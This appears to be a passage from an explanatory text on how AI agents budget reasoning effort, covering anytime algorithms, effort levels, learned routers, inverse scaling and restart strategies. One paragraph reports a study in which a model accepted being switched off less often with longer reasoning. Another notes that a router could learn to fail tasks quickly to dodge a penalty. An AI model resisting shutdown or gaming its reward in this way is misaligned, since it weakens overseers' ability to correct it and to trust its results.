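The value of one computation can also depend on the next. Suppose B is worth $16 if it passes two independent checks and $4 otherwise. Each check costs $0.60, and B has a 50% chance of passing it. The expected value of B is $7. If B passes the first check, its expected value rises to $10, the same as A, so the first check alone can't improve the decision, and an agent that judged each computation separately wouldn't run it. But there is a 25% chance that B passes both checks and the agent gains $6, which makes the expected improvement $1.50. The agent runs the second check only if B passes the first, so the average cost is $0.90 and the expected net gain is $0.60.

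To avoid this mistake, the agent has to plan its own thinking several computations ahead. With ten possible computations at each point, there are 1,000 sequences of three, so choosing the best one can take more work than the original decision. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that time spent deciding whether to reason may leave less time for reasoning about the problem. Practical systems therefore use simple rules to make this choice or learn how to make it in training.

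### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready at every moment and keeps improving it as long as it runs. It keeps the best answer so far, so more time never makes the result worse. Monte Carlo tree search works roughly this way, although its latest choice isn't always better than an earlier one.

Shlomo Zilberstein's work on anytime algorithms in the 1990s uses performance profiles, which record how the quality of an answer typically rises with computing time. An agent can compare the profile with the penalty for waiting and stop when another second would lose more through delay than it would gain in quality. This requires a profile that fits the current problem. According to the textbook, the penalty for waiting is also rarely linear and often depends on deadlines that the agent doesn't know.

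A reasoning model usually writes its answer after its reasoning, so cutting it off early may leave no answer. A developer can get around this by running the model repeatedly with limits of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. If a deadline arrives just before the 8,000-token attempt ends, the agent has used almost 15,000 tokens and has an answer from the 4,000-token attempt. If it had known the deadline, it could have used all those tokens on a single attempt, which would have been at most about four times as long. With ten options at each step, a fourfold difference in tokens changes planning depth by 0.6 steps.

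### Effort settings in current models

Users of many current models choose an effort level instead of a number of tokens. Claude models have up to five levels, from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides whether and how long to think based on each request. At low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at high, the usual default, it almost always thinks. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* describes a similar scale for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, from none to max.

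These levels don't fix the number of tokens. With Claude Opus 4.5 and older models, users set a limit on thinking tokens. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists newer models that reject such a limit, including Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5. Users of these models can still cap the total output of a request, but they can't separately set T, the number of tokens for deliberation.

Effort also affects how an agent uses tools. Anthropic's *Effort* explains that at lower levels Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. An agent at low effort may therefore open fewer files and think less about each one. The guide recommends the second-highest level, xhigh, for coding tasks that take more than half an hour and have budgets in the millions of tokens. It warns that the highest level, max, costs much more for a small gain in quality on most work, and can lead to overthinking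 on some simpler tasks.

Changing the effort level between requests makes part of the cached history unusable, because the level is part of the text that the model reads. In Anthropic's example, a change from high to medium forces the model to process 3,546 tokens again. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens could lose more this way than it saves by using a few hundred fewer tokens to think. Anthropic recommends instead adding a sentence to the newest message, such as a request to answer without deliberating, which keeps the earlier history in the cache. On Anthropic's latest models, users can also set effort for individual turns, a feature that AWS lists as a beta.

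### Matching effort to difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues adjusted the amount and kind of inference compute to each question's difficulty. This was over four times as efficient as generating a fixed number of answers to every question and taking the best. They tested both searching with a model that scores each reasoning step and letting the language model adapt its answers as it went. Which method worked better depended on the question's difficulty.

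A small example shows where such savings come from. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions correctly on 95% of attempts, 100 medium ones on 30% of attempts and 100 hard ones never. With four attempts at every question, it solves nearly all the easy ones and 76 of the medium ones, or 176 in total. With two attempts at each easy question, ten at each medium one and none at the hard ones, it solves 197, and the average is still four attempts per question. To solve 197 with equal effort, the model would need ten attempts at each question, so knowing the difficulty in advance saves 60% of the compute.

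This example assumes that the agent can identify a correct answer and determine how hard each question is before starting. A further difficulty is that an agent's mistake at one step changes the steps that follow.

In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose low, medium or high effort before each step a larger agent takes. To label the training steps, they took successful runs, preferring the shortest, and gave the agent the same situation three times at each effort level. Each step's label was the lowest level that led to the right action all three times. In the training data for customer-service tasks, 57% of steps needed only low effort and 28% needed high.

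They then trained the small model, which they call a router, to explain briefly how hard the next step looks and predict the label. For customer-service tasks, they added reinforcement learning with a large reward for completing the task and a small penalty for effort. The penalty applied only to successful runs, because otherwise the router could have learned to fail difficult tasks quickly to reduce its penalty.

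The table gives success rates for an agent based on gpt-oss-20b, with the average number of reasoning tokens per task in brackets:

| Tasks | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Effort chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 35.0% (223) | 47.3% (1,198) | 54.8% (8,756) | 58.5% (4,141) |
| Airline customer service | 32.0% (250) | 42.0% (1,961) | 38.0% (17,472) | 42.0% (2,653) |
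| Research questions | 8.0% (332) | 34.0% (3,590) | 42.7% (12,276) | 41.3% (6,781) |
| Tasks on websites | 37.4% (520) | 42.6% (4,170) | 45.0% (21,424) | 46.5% (11,723) |

The router used 45% to 53% fewer reasoning tokens than constant high effort on three of the four task sets and 85% fewer on the airline tasks, with little or no loss of success. But on the airline tasks, constant medium effort matched the router's success rate with a quarter fewer tokens. The token totals imply that there were only about 50 airline tasks, so the difference between 38% and 42% success is about two tasks. A developer should compare a router with every fixed effort setting before adding it.

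On the research questions, high-effort runs used three times as many tokens per step as low-effort runs and took 12 times as many steps. An estimate based on tokens per decision would miss most of the difference in total tokens.

The router uses tokens too. Before each step, it reads the history and writes up to five sentences, which is longer than the agent's own thinking at low effort on the shop tasks (15 tokens on average). The router is still worthwhile on those tasks because it is a much smaller model and saves about 350 tokens per step compared with high effort. For an agent that already runs at low effort most of the time, the saving would be too small to justify the router.

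On the website tasks, the router mostly chose low effort for the first few steps, such as opening the right page. It chose high effort more often later, and most often when the agent had to go back from a wrong page or change its plan. The same router also worked with the larger gpt-oss-120b, where it used 23% fewer tokens than high effort but had a success rate 2.6 percentage points lower.

### Learning when to plan or stop searching

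An agent can also learn to control its own effort without a separate router. Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to begin its output with a plan when one was useful and otherwise to act directly. They first had the 70-billion-parameter Llama model play 1,024 games, planning every 2 to 12 steps, and trained the smaller model to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded progress in the game and could subtract a penalty for the tokens in each plan.

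The trained 8B agent scored 0.387 on the survival game and the untrained 70B model scored 0.379. That difference is too small to mean much, but the 8B agent used 85% fewer tokens. Both stages of training mattered. When Paglieri and colleagues left out the imitation stage, the agent that could plan did worse than one that never planned. Instructions alone also failed, because models told to plan only when necessary usually planned either at every step or not at all.

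With a higher penalty on planning tokens, the agent wrote fewer plans without losing much performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had learned to do some of the planning within its weights. If so, an agent that writes fewer planning tokens may not be planning less. They also found that people could guide the agent with written plans. Given human plans, it completed the game by collecting diamonds, which no agent had managed alone.

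Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* (2025) applies the same idea to tree search. The program can explore another state, return to the current one, or stop searching and act. Each choice carries a small penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the program to search only as long as further search is worth the penalty. Wang tested it on a puzzle where the aim is to choose, from nine items of different weights and values, the most valuable set a bag can carry.

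With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the program scored 0.954 after penalties and averaged 3.4 search steps per decision. The best version with a fixed number of steps used nine and scored 0.932. A perfect solution without any search would have scored 1.

The program searched more where mistakes mattered more. In the ordinary puzzle, it barely searched before its first choice and searched more later. Wang also tested a version that gave a large bonus for a perfect solution, which one bad first choice could rule out. In that version, the program often searched for the maximum of 20 steps before its first choice, although its average was only about nine.

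Learning to stop didn't always help. When search was free or almost free in the version with the larger bonus, fixed search scored higher. With the largest penalty, the program stopped too early in both bonus versions and did worse than fixed search. The puzzle also has only nine items, which make 512 possible combinations, so the result isn't evidence that a program can learn to stop well in problems too large to search completely.

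### Misjudging difficulty

An agent that varies its effort has to identify hard steps before working on them, and large models don't necessarily do this well. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the effort level for the gpt-oss agent. On the shop tasks, the agent then used about as many tokens as with constant medium effort, but succeeded 40.0% of the time instead of 47.3%. On the website tasks, it used more than twice as many tokens as with medium effort and still succeeded slightly less often. GPT-5 may have broader knowledge than the small router, but it wasn't trained on where this particular agent fails.

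Underestimating difficulty usually does more damage than overestimating it. Suppose 5% of steps are hard, the agent fails every hard step at low effort and passes every one at high effort, and a single failed hard step ruins the task. If a router identifies 90% of hard steps, each step has a 0.5% chance of ruining the task. The agent then completes 86% of 30-step tasks but only 61% of 100-step ones. Treating an easy step as hard would only waste tokens. A router for long tasks should therefore choose high effort whenever a step's difficulty is uncertain, which reduces the savings.

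Agents can still waste significant effort on routine steps. Since 57% of the customer-service steps needed only low effort, an agent that always runs at high effort thinks longer than necessary on most of them. A change in default settings can cause this without anyone choosing it. AWS warns that if a developer moves a program that didn't use thinking with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without changing the settings, the program will start producing thinking tokens, and the developer will pay for them.

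### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also cause mistakes. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one, the prompt says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% because it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

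Models also made simple questions harder by mistaking them for familiar puzzles. One prompt describes a room in which two people probably share a birthday, as in a well-known probability puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the puzzle, and long reasoning gave them more chances to do so. Adding more irrelevant text sometimes improved accuracy by making the puzzle harder to recognise.

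In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours spent studying was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly. Giving it a few examples of real students largely corrected this. An agent that can check its guesses against data is therefore less prone to this error than one that can only reason.

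Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and training may fix some of the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding good reasoning as well as correct answers removed the decline in a model that answers questions about sound. When training also penalized overthinking, the model's accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

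Longer reasoning changed some answers on safety tests as well as accuracy. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it would accept being switched off, it accepted in 60% of answers without reasoning and 47% with the longest reasoning. The share for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most other safety tests showed little or no trend. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real, so these answers are weak evidence about what it would do. But a safety test that uses only the average amount of reasoning could miss behaviour that appears on the few tasks where an agent thinks much longer.

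### Heavy tails and restarts

The number of tokens an agent uses can vary widely between attempts at the same task. In a search with random choices, an early mistake can lead into a large region that contains no solution. Such mistakes may be rare, but the search can take exponentially longer to recover from them.

Suppose half of all runs take 1 minute, a quarter take 2, an eighth take 4, and so on, with each doubling in length half as likely. The median is 1 minute, but the average is infinite, because every possible length adds half a minute to it. The measured average would typically be around 5 minutes over 1,000 runs and around 10 over a million. Distributions like this, where rare long runs dominate the average, have heavy tails. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues found heavy tails in the running times of programs that solve puzzles such as completing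 a partly filled Latin square. The same program could solve the same puzzle almost at once or run for an extremely long time, depending only on its random choices.

The remedy is to give up early and start again with different random choices. In the example, a planner that restarts after every minute has a 50% chance of success each time, so it needs 2 minutes on average. If the best time to restart is unknown, the planner can use a sequence of limits that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed in 1993: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. They proved that this keeps the expected time within a logarithmic factor of what the best limit would give.

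Restarting doesn't help if every attempt needs the same amount of work. A task that always takes ten minutes never finishes under a five-minute limit. An agent that restarts loses what it has learned about a program unless it keeps notes. It also can't take back an email it has sent. A language model may repeat the same wrong idea in every attempt, and then more attempts won't find the solution.

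The evidence for heavy tails in language-model agents is mixed. Successful runs in Jorgensen and colleagues' data had similar lengths, which suggests that tails are short on tasks that agents can solve, but Bai and colleagues found differences of up to thirtyfold between runs on the same task.

An experiment with logic puzzles by Gema and colleagues suggests how some of this variation arises. They sampled five answers to each puzzle and ranked them by length, so difficulty was the same for short and long answers. The longest answers were correct less often. The shortest worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tried every possibility and reconsidered conclusions already reached. Accuracy declined less with length, and less consistently, when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. Part of the decline therefore probably comes from bad starts that lead to long answers,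 rather than from length itself. An agent that has started badly might do better by starting again, since stopping early won't correct the error.

### What to report instead of an average

A useful report of an agent's effort gives the distribution of tokens per decision. Anthropic's service makes this possible for Claude, because it reports the number of thinking tokens in each response. Suppose an agent's log for one day looks like this, with 200 tokens for each alternative:

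| Number of turns | Thinking tokens per turn | Alternatives per turn | Steps ahead with ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,445 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

The average turn uses 562 tokens, or fewer than three alternatives, but none of these turns is close to that length. The five longest make up 0.1% of all turns but use a third of the tokens. They are also easy to miss in a small sample. If one turn in 1,000 is this long, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none.

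The report should also state the cap, what it covers and how many runs reached it, since those runs might have used far more without it. Anthropic's output limit applies to a single request. An agent that makes 30 requests with a limit of 16,000 tokens each can write 480,000 tokens, and any agents it starts can write more. Only the program that runs the agents can enforce a limit on the whole task.

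A low cap can also remove the most useful work. In the example of 100 tasks, a cap of 500,000 tokens would lower the average from 100,000 to 34,500 and affect only five tasks, but those may be the ones people needed an agent for. The report should therefore say when an agent may exceed the cap. A developer could let the agent continue if it has passed more tests since the last check, restart it if it hasn't, and require a person's approval beyond a second, higher limit.

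Another option is to tie the cap to the remaining budget. According to Wang, AlphaZero used a twentieth of its remaining time for each move in its matches. With 5 million tokens, that rule allows 250,000 for the first decision and slightly less for each later one, leaving about half the budget after 14 decisions. The agent can then consider at most 1,250 alternatives per decision, which is enough to search exhaustively 3.1 steps ahead with ten options at each step. It could search 4.4 steps ahead if one decision could use the whole day's tokens.
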